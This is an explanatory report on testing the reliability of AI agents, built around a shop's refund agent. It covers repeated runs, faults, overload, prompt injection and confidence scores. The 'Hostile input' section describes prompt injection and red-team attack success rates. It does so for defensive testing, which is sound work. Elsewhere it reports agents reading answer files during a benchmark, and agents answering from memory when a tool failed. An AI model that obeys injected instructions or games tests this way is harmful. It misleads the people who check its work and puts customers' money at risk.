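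The τ-bench scores on the dashboard seem to be based on three runs per task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5's accuracy there is 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. The model's outcome consistency is exactly what the formula gives for mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks and consistent results on the other 21.

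### What the study found

Reliability improved slightly overall over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On GAIA, Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's open-ended questions leave more ways to go wrong.

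Whether the reliability gains are "small" depends partly on the scale. On GAIA, the oldest model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, had an accuracy of 13% and a reliability of 0.69. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had 79% and 0.84, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. The rise in reliability closes about half the gap to a perfect score, though it is smaller than the rise in accuracy. An average of such different quantities has no natural unit, so the separate metrics are more useful to someone deciding about a particular system.

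GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 on GAIA means that between about 42% and 63% of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others, because a task with mixed results over five runs scores either 0.36 or 0.04. The best score on GAIA was 0.84, which means mixed results on about a fifth of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku both reached it, but Haiku did so by failing most questions every time, so a consistency score means little without the model's accuracy.

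Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. This complicates an audit even when the result is right, because the reviewer can't compare a run with a standard sequence. Cost and time also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers think this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

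Older figures for outcome consistency are wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post about the first draft. Their original formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, even if the model succeeded four times out of five. With the corrected formula, the 15 models range from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks.

**Rewording.** Robustness to rewording varied more between models than any other kind of robustness. On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, so it lost nearly a third of its successes when the same questions were reworded in the style of a hurried user. GPT-5.5 lost 9% on GAIA and nothing on τ-bench. An airline request in τ-bench leads to one of a few possible tool calls however the customer phrases it, but an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different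 web search and build on what it finds.

Such a test depends on the quality of its rewordings. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. In another sample, from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, a customer's "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me---three total", which could mean hand luggage. An organisation that has a language model write its rewordings should have a person read them.

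**Faults and changed formats.** Most models scored close to 1.00 here, and the researchers conclude that agents handle technical failures well. However, their test was gentle. In their published code, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent, so when faults occur on 20% of calls, the agent sees a failure on about 2% of calls. Studies devoted to faults vary their intensity, as Gupta does in *ReliabilityBench* (2026).

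Newer models are better calibrated, but they are not always better at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.63 for calibration and 0.77 for discrimination, while its successor, 3.5 Flash, scored 0.79 and 0.57. Random guessing would score 0.5 for discrimination. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check. On τ-bench, both measures improved between OpenAI's last two generations. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.73 for calibration and 0.57 for discrimination, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 and 0.72.

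The τ-bench rules include checking the customer's identity, charging and refunding the right amounts, and making no changes without authority. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, according to the compliance score in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2 did so in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%. If each model had 78 runs, GPT-5.2 broke rules in four and GPT-5.5 in five, far too few to tell which of the two is safer. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The GPT models broke rules much less often than Claude 3 Haiku, but their violations were not much milder, with an average severity between "medium" and "high" for all three models.

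The study's newest model dates from May 2026, and Princeton had added no others to the dashboard by late November. The scores therefore don't show how later models behave.

### How far to trust the scores

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a good agent look unreliable. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the verified τ-bench tasks describes the problems with the 24 tasks that the researchers dropped. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, some required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel, and some tasks asked for flights on dates already past. An agent that correctly followed the policy failed such a task and, if confident, also looked overconfident.

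In draft results, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports 52% accuracy and a calibration of 0.68 on all 50 tasks. With the faulty tasks removed, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 68% and 0.81 for the same model on the 26 verified tasks. The removed tasks may also have been harder, which would explain part of the difference. Consistency did not reliably improve. This makes sense, since an agent that fails a task every time because of a wrong answer key is still perfectly consistent.

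Mistakes in the test software can also raise the agent's score. While checking their GAIA set-up, the researchers found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, could tell from a folder name which benchmark they were taking, and sometimes went straight to a website that hosted the answers. A missing software component, however, had made them fail every task that involved a spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems before the final version. The shop could easily make similar mistakes with its refund agent, for example by leaving the correct payee in a field that the agent can read.

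They also tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that passes tool results to the model and carries out its actions. A different scaffold can change scores dramatically. Princeton University's *HAL* page, which covers a wider set of benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench benchmark with another scaffold, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

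The compliance and severity scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. The researchers leave human checking of these scores to future work. They also warn that a temperature of zero may overstate reliability, since some agents are most accurate at a higher temperature.

Two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, and 26 tasks are a small sample even of airline requests. If repeated runs of a task mostly agree, 26 tasks count for little more than 26 independent cases, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Differences of a few points between recent models on τ-bench are therefore too small to rank them. The shop should apply the study's methods to its own requests and scaffold, and treat the published scores as a reason to do so.

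### Longer tasks

The refund agent needs only a few steps per request, but agents that do longer tasks have more chances to fail. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time.

Khanal and colleagues measured how success changes with length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. They ran ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, which came to 23,392 completed runs. They set the temperature at 0.7 to bring out the variation. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rates were:

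| Time a person would need | Average success in a single run |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. The average score, which included partial credit for finished subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes require only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length require 15 to 25. The number of steps an agent must take is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the time a person would need.

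Results on short tasks were a poor guide to results on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B each succeeded on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest tasks Llama succeeded on 55% and Qwen on 34%. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. An organisation should test an agent on tasks of the same length as those it will do in use.

Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Their evidence is mixed. They assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent errors it should have succeeded on 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones, but it scored 22%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted.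 DeepSeek V3, for example, scored 85% against a prediction of 74%.

The researchers recommend splitting long tasks into short segments, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 80% to its short-task rate of 93%. That estimate holds only if one failed segment doesn't make the whole task fail. If a task has four segments and all must succeed, the success rate is 0.929^4, or 74%, which is lower than the 80% without splitting. Splitting helps if someone can check each segment and have the agent redo a failed one. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each segment succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole task 98%. Another common remedy, a notepad in which the agent records what it has learned, improved none of the ten models on longer tasks and made six of them worse.

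Most of these figures are averages over single runs, so they show that agents succeed less often on long tasks, but not that they become less consistent. The study also left out the leading commercial models, which Khanal and colleagues expect to be more reliable. The absolute figures will soon be out of date, so the differences between kinds of work and the changes in ranking are better reasons to test agents on full-length tasks.

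### Would enough capability make these measures redundant?

One could argue that separate measures of reliability add nothing and that developers should just make agents more capable, because an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant to present ones. The highest average accuracy in their study was 80%, and at that level two agents with the same accuracy can behave as differently as assistants A and B. They add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so agents will stay well short of perfection on them. This second argument is weaker for someone deciding about a real system, because refund requests don't become harder as models improve. An agent could handle them almost perfectly and still fail on the latest benchmark.

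For a given average success rate a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², its value when every task is equally likely to fail. At an 80% success rate it can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so measuring it is informative. At 99% the minimum is 0.96, and at 99.9% it is 0.996, so at these rates the score can hardly distinguish one agent from another.

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability stops being a separate concern at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They concede that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear because they think the step from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

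At 99.9% accuracy, the shop would still have 40 failures a month. It could not tell from a consistency score of 0.996 or more whether they all came from one kind of request or were spread at random, so it would have to read the 40 cases and run each one again.

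## Breaking tools, overloading the system and feeding it hostile input

Repeated and reworded tasks show how an agent behaves under normal conditions. In service, the shop's order database will sometimes be slow, a sale will bring far more requests than usual, and some customers will try to cheat. Testers can create all three conditions in a copy of the shop's systems before the agent handles real money.

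### How to inject faults

Fault injection means causing errors on purpose to see how a system responds. Engineers tested processors and memory this way long before AI agents existed.

The shop starts by listing every point where the refund agent exchanges information with something else. These are the customers' messages, the order database, the payment tool, the company that hosts the model, and the queue through which the agent hands cases to staff. For each one, the shop picks faults that could plausibly happen there:

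| Fault | What the agent receives | A dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply from the payment tool, although the payment may have gone through | Paying again |
| Rate limit | A refusal, because the agent has made too many calls | Dropping a valid refund |
| Malformed or partial reply | A list of orders that breaks off halfway | Telling the customer that the order doesn't exist |
| Changed schema (the layout of the data) | An amount in cents where it used to be in euros | Refunding a hundred times too much |
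| Stale data | Last month's customer record | Paying an account the customer no longer uses |

Each fault also needs a duration. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone repairs the cause, from transient faults, which pass by themselves, and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. Retrying is the right response to a transient timeout but is useless against a revoked password. If the shop tests only one duration, it may choose an agent that always retries or one that always gives up.

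The shop then runs each task with the fault and without it, keeping everything else the same. The software that injects faults should be switched on but idle in the fault-free run, because the software itself could slow the calls down or change them. Agents behave differently between identical runs, so each pair needs several repeats.

Next, testers have to check that the fault reached the agent. Ordinary software often retries a failed call before the agent sees the failure, as it did in the test by Rabanser and colleagues. An agent may also finish without using the broken tool. In 55 of the 450 fault runs by Iannillo and colleagues, no fault occurred. Those runs scored 6.9 out of 10 on average, against 2.7 for the rest, so including them made the agents look more tolerant of faults than they were.

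Finally, the shop compares success, silent errors and damage. For success, it counts the requests that the agent handles correctly without the fault but gets wrong with it. An error is silent if the agent carries on as normal and nothing alerts anyone. To measure damage, the shop should read the payment ledger and the database, since the agent's closing message may report a refund that never happened or leave out one that happened twice.

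### Why a plausible wrong answer is worse than a stop

Suppose the agent handles 190 of 200 test requests correctly when nothing is broken. With timeouts, it fails on 60 of those 190 (32%) and hands them all to staff. With stale customer records, it fails on only 40 (21%), handing 30 to staff and sending refunds to the wrong account in the other 10. If a handover costs €5 of staff time and a misdirected refund costs €300 to put right, the stale records cost €3,150 and the timeouts €300, even though the timeouts cause more failures.

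The shop also learns about the 60 handovers at once, but it learns about the 10 wrong payments only if customers complain or it checks every payment. An agent that receives a bad reply without an error message has no reason to stop. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents collected an average of 7.5 faulty replies per run when a tool returned wrong content that looked normal, compared with 4.2 when it returned error messages.

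Common ways of scoring agents can reward them for answering from memory when a tool fails. In one run, an agent reported that it couldn't reach a map service and offered to try another approach. The language model that graded the runs gave it 0 on every measure. Another agent, refused access to a listing of academic conferences, answered from memory and scored 9.4 out of 10. Its answer happened to be good because the model's training data included plenty about well-known conferences. That data includes nothing about the shop's orders, so an agent that answered from memory would invent them. The shop should therefore sort results into correct, stopped and wrong, and never score a stop the same as a wrong answer.

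### Brief faults and lasting ones

Agents cope well with faults that soon pass, according to ReliabilityBench, which Gupta published in January 2026. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, such as booking the cheapest flight from London to Paris. A program checks the final state of the database, so an agent can't pass by writing a convincing reply. Gupta tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with two agent designs, in 1,280 runs. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures.

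In the main fault setting, 17.5% of tool calls went wrong. Half of these faults were timeouts or temporary rate limits, which an agent can overcome by retrying. The rest were partial replies, changed schemas and stale data. Gupta also tested some faults separately, with 80 runs each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts alone, 78 with partial replies, 77 with the mixture and 75 with rate limits.

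Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and describes agents that abandoned a task when they should have waited and retried. The explanation is plausible, but the ranking rests on a gap of two to four runs, which chance could easily produce. Chance could also easily explain the finding that the simpler design, ReAct, recovers better, since it recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

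In October 2026, Iannillo and colleagues studied lasting faults in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. They gathered 57,240 bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and had GPT-4o sort the failures by type and duration. About 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or unusable content and 10% were late or missing replies. About 91% were permanent. People seldom report a timeout that went away, so this mix overstates lasting faults, and the researchers treat it as a stress test, not a forecast.

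They then ran 25 tasks with faults drawn from this mix, using two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks. The average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the share of runs that ended without crashing or timing out fell only from 98% to 93%. An operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the drop in task completion.

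Much of that 60% follows from the design of the test. The software picked one fault at the first tool call and, if the fault was permanent, applied it to every later call to any tool. It most often picked a permanent error message, which left the agent with no working tools. No agent could have done most of these tasks properly, so the study mainly shows how agents behave in a total outage. They tended to retry with slightly different inputs, as if the fault were temporary. The refund agent would need to hand the case over after a fixed number of attempts.

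The study's evidence for its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is thin. The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, but the 95% range for the difference runs from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better. The researchers say they can't exclude a modest effect, but an effect of 37 points would be large. The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), though chance could explain that too. Without faults the two models scored almost the same on these tasks, so we can't infer much from the comparison about how a much more capable model would do. The choice of framework may matter more, but the evidence for that is also borderline, and the frameworks made different numbers of tool calls.

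### Faults in messages between agents

Some organisations divide a job among several agents, which adds an interface wherever one agent sends messages to another. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these messages arrive late, incomplete, altered or not at all. They used 100 tasks, including shopping, office work and software engineering, with DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen. In all, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80% of the affected runs failed.

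The researchers had full detection records for 8,335 failures and found that 21% were silent. The share depended on the kind of fault:

| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Final evidence lost or too late | 0% |

A message with three fields missing still reads like a normal message, so the next agent usually accepts it, whereas a message that never arrives visibly stalls the work. Some of these silent failures were mild, however, because Zhou and colleagues counted a run as failed if its final result didn't rest on the right evidence, even when the answer was correct. This happened in one run on a Reddit task.

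They also compared three ways of arranging the agents. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, whose findings go to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical layout, one supervisor does the planning, checking and deciding. The flat layout is like the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its findings straight to the final agent. Under faults, the flat layout succeeded 53% of the time and the other two about 3%.

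The flat layout's advantage comes entirely from the second route. When the worker's findings got lost on the way to the verifier, the flat layout raised success by about 66 percentage points. When the fault came before the worker had sent anything, the layout made less than one point of difference. In a smaller test, the flat layout succeeded in all 18 runs while the direct route was intact, but never succeeded once the fault affected every route. A backup that depends on the same database or network as the original gives no protection when the shared part fails.

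A second route also does little about silent failures, which fell only from 17.6% of runs in the sequential layout to 16.6% in the flat one. Because most of the visible failures disappeared, silent ones rose from 19% of all failures to 52%. A company that judged the flat layout by its success rate would see a great improvement and might relax its checks, even though the remaining failures are harder to notice.

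Zhou and colleagues then tried two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 68% of them. Checking that a message contained the required evidence, and fetching it again if not, fixed the other 32%. No failure was fixed by both methods, so a system needs both. The second works only if the agent fetches the evidence from its original source, because another copy of a damaged message is damaged too. The refund agent, for example, would check that an order record has a date, an amount and a payment account, and query the database again if one is missing.

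### Where the fault studies agree

At first sight the results conflict, since some researchers found almost no effect and others found that most runs failed. Most of the difference comes from how long the faults lasted and whether the agent had a way round them:

| Study | Faults the agents met | Could they recover? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | About 2% of calls, after automatic retries | Often, by trying again | Success almost unchanged |
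| Gupta | 17.5% of calls | By trying again, for about half | 94% to 99% of runs succeeded in the separate fault tests |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Every call, in most runs | Hardly ever | Average score fell by 60% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages at one chosen stage | Only with another source for the information | 80% of runs failed |

This also explains why timeouts were nearly harmless in Gupta's test but led to failure 73% of the time in the test by Zhou and colleagues. Gupta's agents could call the tool again, whereas those in the other test often had no second chance to get the message. A supplier's claim that its agent "tolerates faults" therefore means little unless the supplier also states how long the faults lasted and how many retries the agent was allowed.

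The studies disagree about partial replies. These made Gupta's agents fail in 2 of 80 runs, but in the test by Zhou and colleagues they caused failure 86% of the time, more often than any other fault. This is probably because Gupta checked only the final state of the database, while Zhou and colleagues also checked the evidence. Iannillo and colleagues didn't test replies that break off partway, so their study can't settle the disagreement. The shop should test partial replies on its own tasks because they so often went unnoticed.

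All three fault studies suggest that changing the model helps less than improving the software around it. In Gupta's study, GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was no more reliable. In Zhou and colleagues' study, changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27%. None of the three tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at noticing that a reply looks wrong but still can't read a message that never arrived.

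### Twice the highest load

An overloaded system produces many of these faults at once, as tools slow down, refuse calls and return incomplete replies. Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms whose algorithms place orders on financial markets to test for overload every year. Each firm must test whether its systems can withstand twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months, and twice its highest trading volume in that period. It must keep these tests away from the live system.

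ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, explained in a supervisory briefing that message volume is relatively simple to test, but trading volume is harder because a trade runs through a whole cycle, from creating the order to processing it afterwards. It therefore asks firms for reasonable assurance that they could handle double the trading volume.

The rule also requires firms to test whether the controls and procedures around the trading software withstand the stress. These include the function that cancels all open orders, the alerts that must appear within five seconds, and the plans for when staff are unavailable. A trading system that handled double the load would still fail to meet the standard if its alerts arrived ten minutes late.

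No equivalent figure exists for AI services in general, although *Europe calls for wider stress testing of AI models* (Khasawneh, 2025) reported that ESMA wanted stress tests for AI models in finance. The shop can adapt the trading rule. If its busiest hour in the past six months brought 180 requests, it should test the agent with 360 in an hour. Its claim covers only 200 an hour, so during the test the agent can make customers wait or turn them away, but it should not get more refunds wrong. The shop therefore has to check the refunds made under load as well as the response times.

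Six months of history is too little for a shop with a Christmas season, because a test in November would leave out the previous December. The corresponding rule for trading venues, which Better Regulation reproduces, starts from the highest message count of the past five years. A new service has no history, so it must work from a forecast and allow a wider margin.

Retries also add to the load. If the software tries a failed database call four times before reporting an error, and the agent then repeats the whole lookup twice, one lookup becomes 12 calls. If the database fails when traffic doubles, it receives 24 times its normal number of calls, which may keep it from recovering. The shop should run the load test together with a fault and count the calls to each tool and to the model's host.

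People are often the first part of the system to run out of capacity. Suppose the agent hands over 5% of requests in the busiest hour, or 9 cases, to a single employee who can handle 10 an hour. If traffic doubles and faults raise the share of handovers to 20%, the employee receives 72 cases an hour, eight times as many. After three hours, 186 customers are waiting. Waymo's remote staff have faced a similar surge of requests from its cars. A load test that replaces the staff with a program that answers instantly would miss this problem, so the shop should run at least one drill with the people who will do the job.

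### Hostile input

Besides accidental faults and heavy traffic, a system can face attackers who look for the input that does the most damage. The main danger for agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a customer's attachment. A language model receives its operator's instructions and this outside content as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

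The easiest test is to run a fixed list of known attacks and count how many succeed. This understates the risk because developers can tune a model to the list, and because a real attacker sees how the system responds and changes the next attempt. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gives a single score on known attacks for GPT-5.5, Google publishes no injection test for Gemini 3, and Anthropic reports how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts.

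Anthropic's models therefore provide the best record. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the two later models from TechFeed, a Japanese news digest.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025), older benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
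| Opus 4.6 (February 2026), coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with extra safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026), newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 (mid-2026), newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

One can't calculate the right-hand column from the middle one. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 38% of attacks would succeed within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 34% and 63%, so attacks succeeded early on some targets and kept failing on others. Testers have to repeat the attempts to find out which kind of target they have.

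The two sets of figures for Opus 4.6 show that the setting matters as much as the model. The shop therefore needs results for its own agent, which reads messages from strangers and can pay out money.

Progress since 2025 has been rapid, but not as rapid as the table suggests. TechFeed reports that Claude models had almost reached the ceiling of the older benchmark, so its makers replaced it, and the figures from the two can't be compared. The newer one is again a fixed list, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Opus 5's 2% therefore measures only how it handles those attacks, not how it would fare against someone who had studied the model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

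Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. By the 3/p rule, 129 clean results rule out only attack success rates above about 2.3%, and only for attacks like those in the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, similarly wrote that 6,000 failed attempts in another test gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

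A contest among human attackers gets closer to the real threat. Gray Swan ran one with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They had to hijack an agent without its user noticing, so every success was also a silent failure. Dziemian (2026) reports that they succeeded against every model.

A success rate per attempt is a poor basis for the shop's decision. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is hostile, or 40 a month. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, about one attack a year would succeed, far below the shop's limit of four severe failures a month. But a successful attack, unlike an ordinary failure, can multiply. The attacker can repeat it the same evening from many accounts and ask for the largest refund the agent will pay.

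The shop should therefore hire people to attack a copy of the whole system, let them see its responses, and set their time and number of attempts in advance. It should record how many attempts they need for a first success, how much money they can then take before an alert reaches someone, and how many honest customers the defences block. Willison advises against deploying a system if a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

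## Testing whether the system knows when it is likely to be wrong

The tests so far count failures after they happen. In service, the shop has to decide before each refund is paid whether to let the agent pay it or have a person check it first. To make that decision, the shop needs a confidence score, a number for each request that estimates the chance the agent has handled it correctly.

### Where a confidence score comes from

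The shop can ask the agent how sure it is, from 0 to 100, as Rabanser and colleagues did. It can also use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Both methods take little effort, but their accuracy depends on how the developer trained the model. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that language models' self-estimates were becoming more accurate until developers fine-tuned the models on human preferences, which made the estimates much worse.

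Another method is to run the request several times, stopping before any payment, and count how often the agent proposes the same refund. Four matching proposals out of five give a score of 0.8. This would expose the random errors of the airline's assistant B, but not the mistake that assistant A makes every time. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so five matching answers are much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

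The last option is a separate predictor, often called an assessor, which is usually a small statistical model that learns from past cases which kinds of request the agent gets wrong. It may need only a few facts about each case. In a contest where AI agents had to find rewards in a virtual arena, the agent's identity and the reward's size and position predicted success almost as well as all the recorded features of the task. The shop might try the refund amount, the age of the order and the number of customers with the same name.

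An assessor can also work before the agent starts, which avoids running the agent on cases it is likely to fail. But the assessor needs hundreds or thousands of past cases that someone has marked right or wrong.

### Three ways to check the score

To measure **calibration**, testers group the cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that succeeded. If the agent reports 80% confidence on 200 requests and gets 140 (70%) right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by group size.

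**Discrimination** is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Statisticians call it the AUROC. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

**The Brier score** is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the Brier score and the calibration error from 1, so that higher is better.) If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is

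p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

This is lowest when f equals p, so an agent gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

The three measures can disagree. Take 1,000 refund requests on which the agent makes 100 errors, and three possible confidence scores:

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 90% on every request | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
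| Sorted: 65% on 200 requests (130 right), 96.25% on the other 800 (770 right) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.074 |
| Timid: the same two groups, but stating 40% and 60% | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.192 |

The flat score, like the agent that reported 80% on every task, doesn't help the shop decide which requests to check. The timid score has by far the worst Brier score, but the shop can easily repair it. Past results show that "40%" means 65% in practice and "60%" means about 96%, and relabeling them that way produces the sorted score. Relabeling can't repair the flat score, because it is the same for every request. A buyer who compared the two only by Brier score would choose the flat one, even though the timid one is more useful.

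The Brier score also improves when the tasks get easier. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence scores about 0.01, far better than any score in the table, but its reported confidence doesn't help identify which cases will fail.

### Which kind of score predicts best

Zhou, Casares and colleagues compared two of the methods on four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had to put messy data into a standard format. The models' self-estimates had Brier scores of 0.096 to 0.122, slightly better than the assessor's 0.125 to 0.144. Still, when the researchers rejected every case to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Among the remaining cases, 69% of the results were correct, up from 55% overall. However, GPT-3 failed on nearly half the cases, and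 many of those failures were probably easy to predict. An agent that is right 99% of the time gives an assessor fewer failures to learn from, and those failures may have less in common.

A later assessor, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much quantitative reasoning it demands, and predicts whether a given model will answer correctly. Across 15 language models, its average discrimination was 0.84 and its calibration error 0.011. On kinds of task it had not seen in training, the figures were 0.81 and 0.022. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the calibration error tripled to 0.033. These are good results, though none of the models is newer than early 2025. But a score can become less reliable when the work changes, so the shop should test its score on new kinds of request.

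People without such tools are bad at predicting when an AI system will succeed. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which Zhou, Casares and colleagues also describe, ordinary users' predictions had an average Brier score of about 0.25, which is what answering "50%" every time would score. The users judged the system as they would judge a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on a question that looked easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on its staff to pick out suspicious refunds by feel.

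### When to let the agent act alone

Once the shop has a calibrated score, it can calculate where to draw the line. Let c be the chance that the agent is right, H the cost of a review and L the cost of an error. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of errors is (1 − c)L. If a person reviews the case and corrects any error, the cost is H. Acting alone is cheaper when

(1 − c)L < H, which means c > 1 − H/L

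If a review costs €4 and an average error costs €80, the agent should act alone only when its confidence is above 1 − 4/80, or 0.95. At 0.95, one refund in 20 goes wrong, so the expected loss per refund is €4, the same as the cost of a review.

The confidence threshold depends on how much an error would cost, so using the same threshold for every request is wasteful. The agent needs only 60% confidence if an error would cost €10, but 99.9% if it would cost €4,000. A review is never worthwhile if it costs more than the error would.

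The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share r, a review prevents less harm and the threshold becomes 1 − H/(rL). With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, it falls from 0.95 to about 0.94. The drop is small, but it means that the agent acts alone more often when reviewers are careless, even though more errors then get through both with and without review.

Poor calibration does more damage. If the agent is right only 90% of the time when it reports 97%, the shop saves a €4 review by letting it act alone but loses an expected €8 per request. An average over all requests can hide poor calibration, since an agent that is underconfident in English and overconfident in Spanish may look well calibrated overall. The shop should check each important group separately, particularly near the threshold.

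The formula works poorly for severe failures. The shop's limit is one in 10,000, so the agent would have to report its chance of a severe failure to within a hundredth of a percentage point. By the 3/p rule, checking that claim would take about 30,000 cases in which the agent reported that level of confidence and no severe failure occurred. The shop can use confidence scores to reduce ordinary errors, but not to replace a hard limit on payments.

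### What handover achieves

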